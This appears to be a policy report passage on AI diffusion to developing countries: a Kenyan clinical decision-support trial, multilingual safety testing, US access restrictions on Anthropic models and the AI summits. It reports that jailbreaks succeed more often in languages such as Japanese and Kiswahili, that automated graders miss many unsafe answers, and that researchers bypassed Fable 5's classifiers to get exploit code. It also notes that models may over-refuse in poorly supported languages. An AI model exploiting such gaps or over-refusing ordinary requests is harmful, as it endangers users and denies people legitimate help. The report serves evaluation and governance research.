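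Six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with AI wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, much as in the first study. But the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians used antibiotics for fever, prescribed malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they are a reason to doubt that better notes always mean better treatment.

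Clinicians may not have followed enough of the advice. The panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results reflect ordinary practice better than those from Penda's coaching campaign, but they are less informative about what the tool could achieve.

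The trial's funding was also more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

Frontier models have looked stronger in tests on written cases than in the Nairobi trial. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study in Rwanda in which the models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, with a slightly smaller lead in Kinyarwanda. But written cases leave out waiting patients and clinicians who have already made up their minds, so the Nairobi trial is better evidence for a health ministry. The trial supports using AI Consult as an inexpensive check on clinicians' work. It does not support promising that patients will recover more often.

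### Who has to make it safe

OpenAI supplied a model that could comment on almost any condition, unlike Penda's older rule-based reminders. Penda supplied nearly all the clinic-specific safeguards: the local instructions, the thresholds, the removal of names, the silent mode, the incident reviews and the coaching. It could do this because it had used electronic records since 2017 and already employed teams for clinical quality and software. Frontier safety tests for weapons or cyberattacks would not have found the misread abbreviation or the alerts that failed to appear.

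Even a careful deployer can misjudge its own tool, however. Before the redesign, Penda's staff audited 100 answers from the first version and found none harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records of the same version in use and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, only about one in 3,000 samples of 100 answers would contain no harmful ones, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

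The higher figure is uncertain too. A later check of the most serious cases found that many were matters of judgement, and that the model had mostly failed to object to a clinician's mistake rather than introduced a new one. This may partly explain the same review's worrying finding that harmful advice reached the final notes 58% of the time, since a clinician "follows" a failure to object by changing nothing. Penda's follow-up found no patients injured by the advice.

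Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. An ethics committee and several public bodies approved the studies, but only as research. If a clinic chain had installed similar software without studying it, they might never have reviewed it. Agweyu and colleagues think monitoring after launch should be standard, but they doubt that developers and deployers will accept the extra work unless a regulator requires it.

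With a less careful deployer, a health regulator could start by requiring a period in which clinic staff don't see the alerts and local doctors outside the company grade a sample of them. That would expose mistakes about abbreviations, altitude or unavailable drugs before they affected any patient. After launch, the deployer should have to report serious incidents, track how often staff override or ignore urgent alerts, and record which version of the model and prompt produced each alert. Requiring every clinic to repeat the Nairobi trial would be excessive, and would bring back LaForge's problem of missed use for a tool that costs about 4 cents a patient. Independent grading costs much less. The safety review used 30 Kenyan doctors, who trained in a half-day workshop.

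### When the model changes

A regulator in Nairobi has much less control over changes to the model itself. Penda uses GPT-4o over the internet under a commercial licence and cannot keep a copy, because OpenAI has not published the weights. Governments or companies can cut off access for political or security reasons, but routine product changes can also cause trouble. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 18 November 2025 that it would withdraw one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February 2026. Penda may not have used that version, but the 91 days' notice gives an idea of how much warning a clinic might get. The Nairobi trial took 86 days to enrol its patients and another two weeks to follow up the last of them, so a clinic that began a similar trial on the day of the notice would not have finished it before the old model was withdrawn.

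Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch to another model without losing the service, but the new model may not give the same warnings. A model that is better at medicine in general could still send more red alerts, and clinicians might start ignoring them again. It is also unclear which version of the model Penda tested. According to the trial's paper, the tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began in April, so either the model changed partway through or the date is wrong.

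Penda could run a replacement silently beside the old model and have doctors examine the cases where the two disagree. This would take far less time than a trial, but the developer would have to keep both models available long enough. Penda has little leverage to ask for that, because its bill would be only about $16,000 a year, at 4 cents a patient and 400,000 visits. A health ministry buying for a whole country, or several ministries buying together, could require notice periods and fixed versions in the contract.

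The developer could also test new models on Kenyan cases before retiring old ones. Agweyu and colleagues plan to publish anonymised notes from their trial, the model's replies, and the experts' scores for the 2,000 graded cases. OpenAI and its competitors could then check each new model against the judgement of Kenyan doctors, using data that none of them could easily have collected alone.

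## Safety testing in languages other than English

Penda could adapt GPT-4o to Kenyan clinics by writing better instructions, but instructions help much less when a model handles the patient's language poorly. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. It has also confused antibiotics with insecticides, the error Orembo cites. The United Nations panel takes these examples from a 2025 study by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, and concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language until someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for it.

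Researchers have known since at least *All Languages Matter* (2023) that safeguards against harmful requests are also weaker in many languages other than English. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's November 2026 brief by the United Nations staff network UNIN, adds that safety protections are still easier to bypass in some low-resource languages.

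### Why safety in English does not carry over

Language models first learn from text that is mostly in a few languages. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have little text on subjects such as drug doses, and a model does not always use what it learned in English when someone asks in another language. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that models tend to draw on documents in the language of the question. A person who asks about a fever in Quechua may therefore get an answer based on a few poor documents, even if the same model would have answered well in English.

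Models mostly learn to refuse in later training, when developers show them examples of harmful requests and suitable replies. If most of the examples are in English, the model may not recognise the same request in Telugu. *S-Eval* (2024) found that models were less safe in languages with fewer resources, and suggested that each language's share of the training and safety data might be the reason. The gap is not inevitable, though, since the three closed models in that comparison were fairly consistent across languages.

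AI also costs more to use in less common languages. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which developers choose largely by how often strings of letters occur in the training text. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a less common language may break into several. Developers generally charge by the token, so the same sentence costs more and takes longer to process. Song and colleagues estimate that using AI in low-resource languages costs up to five times as much as equivalent use in English, and they call the higher prices and worse answers a "double tax". If Penda's assistant ran entirely in a language at the top of that range, its bill would rise from roughly $16,000 a year to $80,000. Testing costs more for the same reason, so a fixed budget buys fewer tests in the languages that need them most.

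Translated tests can also miss failures. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) gives an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. The local expression for a pregnant woman's waters having broken translates literally as "thrown away water". A test translated from English might use a clinical phrase instead of the expression a woman in labour would use, so a model could pass the test and still miss the emergency.

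### A joint test in ten languages

The main official attempt to measure these gaps came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it changed its name to reflect a focus on testing methods, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member in Africa, and none is in Latin America or South Asia.

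According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the network's pilot test in November 2024 showed that testing in several languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to agree on methods. Every member except the United States then took part in a larger exercise, conducted mostly before February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

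1. The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing test sets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, violations of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its instructions or safeguards. Some prompts were harmless.
2. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, using both people and software, and had native speakers check the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages got only part of the set.
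3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
4. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. People from the institutes then graded them too, and their verdict prevailed where the two differed. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe.

People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The average gap between languages was modest, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Average scores in French and English differed by about one percentage point. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language.

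Jailbreaking produced much larger gaps. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's institute found in its own test that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% on the other model. Japanese has a great deal of digital text and a wealthy market, so scarce data cannot be the whole explanation. One of the two models officially supported only English, which may have contributed.

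For security, these results matter more than the averages. Unlike most farmers or patients, an attacker can try several languages and use whichever works, so a model's protection is only about as good as its safeguards in the least protected language it understands.

Kenya's institute, which graded the Kiswahili answers, found several kinds of failure. A model sometimes gave some of the steps for an illegal act before mentioning that it was illegal. In another case, it said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. When a user asked what to do about a hacked tax account, the model explained how to view the account's transactions. Kiswahili answers also contained more invented material than English ones, and some repeated the question or switched to English.

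In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a single category of harm, more than the overall gap between any language and English. A Kenyan buyer might therefore gain more by choosing the right model than by waiting for models to improve.

These numbers come from Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, which date from 2024, rather than from today's frontier models. The institutes also ran the tests only once per language, with few graders for most languages. The jailbreaking test put the developer's instructions and the user's message into a single block of text, which makes it harder for a model to tell which to obey. That could have raised the failure rates in every language, but it does not explain why the rates were so much higher in Japanese than in English.

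### What the automated grader missed

A model can grade thousands of answers in languages for which testers are scarce, but in the joint exercise the automated grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement was above 5% in six of the ten languages. It arose most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the automated grader often accepted.

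Even these figures understate the problem for anyone who wants to find unsafe answers. The table shows Japan's results for 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people judged unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the automated grader | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the automated grader | 40 | 19 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |

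The automated grader matched human judgments on at least nine in ten answers but missed more than half of the unacceptable ones (59 of 111). Its overall accuracy was misleading, as it was for Telangana's software. A developer who relied on this grader alone would have reported about half the true failure rate.

The automated grader never rejected an answer that the Japanese graders accepted, so its rejections were useful. The Kenyan graders, however, found that it marked some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe and failed to recognise a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. Overall disagreement in Kiswahili was no more than 5%, but the human graders could see the automated verdicts and may have deferred to them, which would make this figure too low. Japan's institute recommends hiding the verdicts from human graders in future.

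### Tests that native speakers write

Better grading would not fix a prompt that is poorly suited to the country where a model is used. One prompt in Telugu asked whether a named resident of Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. Part of the model's reply, in English, was about where the actor Reese Witherspoon was born. The reply shows that the model handled Telugu poorly, but the prompt is a weak test of how a model would protect the privacy of someone in Hyderabad. Canada's institute found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

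Native speakers can avoid such problems by writing prompts from scratch, using local names, laws, scams and expressions. They can also decide what counts as a good answer. UNIN's summary of the November brief says that test sets developed with native speakers let countries assess how systems perform in their own languages and contexts.

Locally written questions make results harder to compare across languages. If Kenyan testers write about mobile money and French testers about bank cards, a lower score in Kiswahili might mean only that the Kenyan questions were harder. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture but accept that full equivalence between languages is hard to achieve. A sensible compromise would be a core set of translated questions that every country uses, plus a larger set that each country writes for itself. Developers could use the core set to compare languages,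 and a health ministry could give more weight to the local questions.

The work is not very expensive by the standards of AI development. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that writing and checking a prompt takes 15 minutes, that grading an answer takes three minutes, and that two people grade each answer. A set of 700 prompts would take 175 hours to write and check, and each new model would take 70 hours to grade. At $50 an hour, each language would cost $8,750 for the test set and $3,500 for each model graded. For 50 languages, the number that the Masakhane African Languages Hub is working on, the test sets would cost about $440,000 and grading would cost $175,000 per model.

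The times and the wage are guesses, and the total leaves out recruitment, computing and management. Medical questions would need clinicians, who cost more. Dialects would also add work. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane hub, points out in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) that people speak Shona differently in different parts of Zimbabwe. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a group of governments and donors could afford it.

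Test sets also become less useful over time. The United Nations panel warns that models can memorise published tests during training, which is why evaluators increasingly keep them private. The joint exercise put its prompts online, so other testers can reuse them, but future models may learn from them. Countries that pay for native-speaker tests should therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

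Song and colleagues note that models still cannot be systematically tested for safety in most low-resource languages, because a refusal is evidence of safety only if the model understood the request. A gibberish reply to a dangerous question does no harm, but it is not evidence that the model has safeguards. Testers should first check whether the model can follow ordinary instructions in the language. If it cannot, a clinic can rule it out without a safety test.

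### Who can repair the model

If a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, the fault is in the model, and anyone with a translation tool can exploit it, inside or outside Kenya. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, treats weak safeguards in other languages as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Even a safety institute in London that cared only about those threats would have a reason to pay for testers in Nairobi. This is strong evidence against completely separating diffusion governance from frontier safety rules, because a diffusion body could find the fault but would have no power over the company that must fix it.

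Deployers can reduce some of the risk themselves. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a change in prompting could reduce ChatGPT's unsafe responses to non-English queries by 42%. More than half would remain, and *All Languages Matter* acknowledges that its own remedies were not sufficient. A deployer's prompt also has no effect on users who reach the model through another service. Retraining an open-weight model locally goes further, but the United Nations panel cautions that it can also weaken safeguards, and a repaired version does not replace copies that other people have already downloaded.

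The main objection to relying on developers is that they have little commercial reason to test safety in languages other than English. Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation argues that "the markets are broken", because companies earn clear returns from English and Mandarin but not from thousands of smaller languages. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch, according to Digital Watch, that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If Vora and Banifatemi are right, countries that import AI need their own testers, even if developers promise to do the testing.

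The objection is more persuasive for bad advice than for weak refusals. If a model helps someone build a weapon because the request is in Tigrinya, it endangers people everywhere, including where the developer has its offices, and could bring new regulation. Mistranslated prescriptions mostly harm Tigrinya speakers, who provide the developer with little revenue. Frontier safety rules might therefore lead developers to fix weak refusals but not translation errors like these.

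They could even make things worse for those speakers. The easiest way to close the loophole may be to have the model refuse more requests in languages it understands poorly, or to stop supporting them. That would block some attackers but also turn away a farmer asking about crop disease. For each language, regulators should ask for both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of ordinary questions that it answers correctly. Local testers would have to supply much of the evidence on whether ordinary questions are answered correctly.

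Few developing countries have an institute that could do this, and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, thinks many are unlikely to get one soon. In February 2026 her group and others launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, through which research and civil society organisations plan to build multilingual tests and write guidelines for government purchasing. The purchasing guidelines may be more important than the tests, because they could give developers a financial reason to act on the results.

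Existing arrangements for passing on test results are weak. Leading companies made voluntary commitments on multilingual testing in New Delhi that month, but the institutes' joint exercise could only offer "potential learnings" to developers, who had no duty to respond. It also kept the two models' scores anonymous, so a ministry in Nairobi can learn that one of them did far worse in Kiswahili, but not which one to avoid. Naming the models alongside their scores would fix that at almost no cost. A stronger rule would require developers to answer a safety institute's findings by a deadline and rerun the same tests before releasing the next version.

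## Restrictions on access to frontier models

The safety institutes that tested models in ten languages could only make suggestions to developers, but the United States government has much more power over American companies. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, which was 2:51 a.m. in India, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A clinic that had just moved to Fable 5 would have had no notice, whereas OpenAI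 gave 91 days' notice when it retired a version of GPT-4o.

### Why the United States acted, and why it relented

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, three days earlier. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anyone who got past all the safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

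The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, blocking Fable 5 did not deny attackers any capability described in the Amazon report. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Officials could also reasonably have feared that a trick that worked once on a model this capable would lead to more harmful ones.

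Neither worry explains why the order covered all foreigners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration was concerned about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. An order based on nationality also blocks foreigners with legitimate uses, such as a hospital's security engineer in Lagos, and does not stop American criminals from using the model.

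On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter allowing this did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), so Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

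The shutdown probably did little direct harm in developing countries. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and few organisations could have grown dependent on a model in three days. But it set a precedent. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation and says companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. Once companies can check this, a similar order could cut off foreigners alone. In June, American customers also lost Fable 5, so they had their own reasons to want it back.

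### Limits that companies set

Anthropic had already been restricting an earlier version of Mythos since April, without a government order. In June, OpenAI accepted a looser arrangement for its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it first released them to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process, if it became permanent, would keep the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that general release was due on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

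Anthropic went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company acting alone can keep its own model off the market, but it has much less control over when attackers get an equally capable one.

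Whether a company or a government restricts access to a frontier model makes little difference to a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka. Either way, people in the United States decide who gets the model and when, and the ministry has no formal way to ask for an exception.

### The chip caps of 2025

The Biden administration had tried a more systematic approach in January 2025, in its last days in office. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion used "diffusion" to mean the spread of chips and models between countries. It divided the world into three tiers:

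1. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could import advanced AI chips with few limits.
2. Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, had a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it, and companies that met security conditions could apply for more.
3. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could import almost none.

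The caps would have affected some developing countries much more than others. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has secured more than 38,000 AI chips (Kumar, 2026, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). If all of them were as powerful as an H100, they would fill about three-quarters of the 50,000-chip cap, before counting any large purchases by private Indian companies. Malawi could not have afforded or powered anywhere near that many chips. The framework was therefore mainly a problem for larger developing countries that wanted their own computing industry.

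It also did not stop anyone from using a model over the internet, because it controlled exports of chips and of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. Penda's clinics would have noticed no change, whereas the 2026 order cut off users' access.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rules would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In June 2026, four months after promoting American technology exports in New Delhi, the administration briefly denied access to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

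### India debates a model of its own

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the order revived a debate there about whether the country needs its own frontier model. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire allocation. The government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy.

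Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, is as worried about dependence as Surya but thinks India can't afford to join the race to build frontier models. In Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI*, he estimates that entering would cost at least $100 billion, which the proposed fund would take 20 years to provide. The United States also restricts access to the chips needed. Vembu wants Indian organisations to use smaller Indian and Chinese open-weight models instead. Others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, want India to concentrate on applications, according to Outlook Business.

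Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that India's protection lies in its market, which is too important for any global AI company to ignore. That is probably true of the companies. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and continued hiring senior staff for India after the shutdown. But the order came from the Commerce Department, which does not depend on Indian customers. Smaller countries have even less leverage over the companies or Washington.

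For most countries, a second supplier is a more realistic safeguard than a national frontier model. A national model built on imported chips would still depend on American export policy. A hospital or tax office could test a backup in advance, ideally an open-weight model on a computer it controls, and rehearse the switch. The backup might be worse, but the service would continue. A public purchasing contract could require these preparations, which would cost a tiny fraction of $5 billion a year. European lawmakers who described Washington's power as a "kill switch" have the same option.

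### What a delay is for

The best argument for restricting a dangerous capability is that it will soon spread anyway, and people need time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Ball estimates that costs fall to a tenth within a year or so, which would mean a hundredth in about two. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

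Toner does not think governments can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. There is a buffer before they spread even without export controls, because frontier models are expensive at first. A restriction may lengthen this buffer, but the extra time is useful only if somebody uses it.

In cybersecurity, finding a flaw is only the first step, according to the national security publication Lawfare. Developers then have to write a fix and check that it does not break anything else, and the people who run the affected systems have to install it. A faulty update can do wide damage, as in 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. AI currently seems to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. Giving defenders a capable model before attackers get one therefore lets them work through a large backlog of newly discovered flaws.

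A country without access also gains something from this. If Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Dhaka can install the update. The programme had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

But Telangana's welfare records and East Africa's mobile money services also run on software written for local use, which Microsoft and Apple have little reason to examine. An update can also increase the danger for anyone slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A country with few system administrators may install updates slowly and so face more attacks after a repair that protects users elsewhere.

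### Early access for defenders in India

All eleven partners that Anthropic named when it launched Glasswing in April were American. Indian organizations gained access next, in June. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the new participants included government agencies as well as companies, though Anthropic did not name them.

That access, whatever its extent, was not enough for the Indian government. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the information technology ministry, said in July that he was negotiating with Anthropic and the American authorities for Mythos. In *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), he still names export restrictions as an obstacle, almost two weeks after the Commerce Department wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Even without a licence requirement,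 Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, did not wait for access to Mythos and set up an isolated "war room" where staff used other AI models to test code, fix flaws and prepare for it. Officials estimated that these substitutes had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) had reported a different claim by Krishnan, that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing. Krishnan's claim is easier to interpret but less reassuring than it sounds, because the remaining testing may well include the flaws that are hardest to find. An attacker with a model like Mythos could exploit those flaws while CERT-In was still unable to detect them.

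CERT-In, India's main cyber agency, got access to Mythos at the start of November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). That was about 130 days after the first American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. If the adaptation buffer lasts a year, CERT-In spent more than a third of it waiting. Even with access, it planned to give the model work gradually, because officials did not want a cure "worse than the problem".

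India has an experienced agency, thousands of programmers and a market that matters to Anthropic. A country with none of these might wait longer for the model and benefit less from it, because someone still has to fix the flaws it finds. The most useful offer to such a country may be a service in which a trusted laboratory scans the code behind its tax system or mobile money network, helps write the fixes, and pays local engineers to install them. Some governments would refuse, with good reason, to show foreigners their code, but they could have the choice.

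Giving the model itself to more governments also carries risks. Each new user is another possible source of leaks, and a government that can use the model to find security flaws in India's power grid can also use it to find them in Pakistan's. The United States has a fair case for deciding access government by government, but this makes it more important to share fixes with the countries it does not trust with the model.

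### Turning to open-weight models

People who lose one model can often use another. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that during the June shutdown, the AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chinese open-weight models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. These examples show how quickly developers can switch, but Lindy is American and the OpenRouter ranking is not limited to developing countries. The Chinese models were also cheaper, which may explain part of the shift.

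Better evidence of uptake in developing countries predates the order. In a report on adoption during 2025, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so people who could not pay for an American subscription had a reason to choose it long before any US restrictions. Further restrictions would add to this existing demand.

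When a firm runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's app, the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, and the firm becomes the last safeguard. Anthropic installed a new classifier for every user of Fable 5 within three weeks of the order, but a firm with its own copy of a Chinese model would have to make such a change itself. It would also have to limit who can use the system, keep records and install safer versions as they appear.

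Penda's staff might manage this, but a small clinic or a district office probably could not. Even so, a small clinic could have good reasons to prefer an open-weight model, because nobody abroad can switch it off and the clinic can keep using the version it has tested indefinitely, which Penda cannot do with GPT-4o. The added security risk may be small for a model that gives advice about crop disease or common infections, but it is greater for one that is good at hacking, because criminals can download it too.

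Restrictions can therefore partly defeat their own purpose. If an order pushes ordinary users to models that no developer monitors, the United States can no longer detect some misuse that it might otherwise have caught. Restricting the few capabilities that the alternatives lack may still be right, but it is much harder to justify withholding a whole general-purpose model over a capability that Kimi K2.7 also has.

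### Pacing or gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a slowdown should not let a few countries or companies control who gets the technology. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) also quotes Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, who said more bluntly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

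One argument for restricting access is that poorly defended countries have the most to lose from misuse. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government agencies did not require a frontier model, and a hospital with no security staff would be an easy target for an attacker who had one. If Anthropic releases a model before its safeguards work, people in Lagos get a better assistant, but criminals can also use it to target them. Developing countries could reasonably want a slower release for that reason alone.

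Dar's objection still applies to how the United States handled the delay in June. A delay helps a poorly defended country only if somebody uses the time to improve its defences. The order shut out defenders in Pakistan and Nigeria along with attackers, set no end date, and then let American defenders back in first. A fairer restriction would cover a specific capability and expire unless the government published reasons for renewing it. It would also reserve some early access, or at least early fixes, for the cyber agencies of countries likely to be attacked.

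American officials made these decisions as security policy, but the decisions also determined how AI would spread to other countries. A separate diffusion body could have helped India test a backup or train its war room staff, but it could not have given CERT-In access to Mythos, which required the agreement of Anthropic and, in practice, the US government. Unless such a body took part in the talks over access, it would learn of decisions only after they had taken effect and would have to plan around them.

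## The New Delhi summit and its charter for AI diffusion

Before the access restrictions of 2026 began, governments had a forum where they could have agreed how to handle them. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park bring together national leaders, companies and researchers roughly once a year. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, two months before Anthropic began restricting access to Mythos. It was the first summit held in a developing country, and the organisers made diffusion its main subject.

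### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They included the United States and China as well as India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) recounts that countries and companies also agreed that governments should test new models before release, and that several governments then set up safety institutes.

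The Seoul summit in May 2024 went further on frontier safety. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Only ten countries and the European Union endorsed the leaders' declaration. None of the ten was a developing country, though India, Kenya and Nigeria joined a ministerial statement the next day.

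The Paris summit in February 2025 widened the agenda to sustainability, human rights and access to infrastructure. Almost 60 countries endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation, while Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute in June.

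Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Park summit declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Britain and the United States, which had founded the first safety institutes, dropped the word months before India did, so its absence in New Delhi is weak evidence that developing countries pushed safety off the agenda once one of them was host. India's theme reflected what many poorer countries wanted, and it also suited the US government.

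### Who endorsed the declaration

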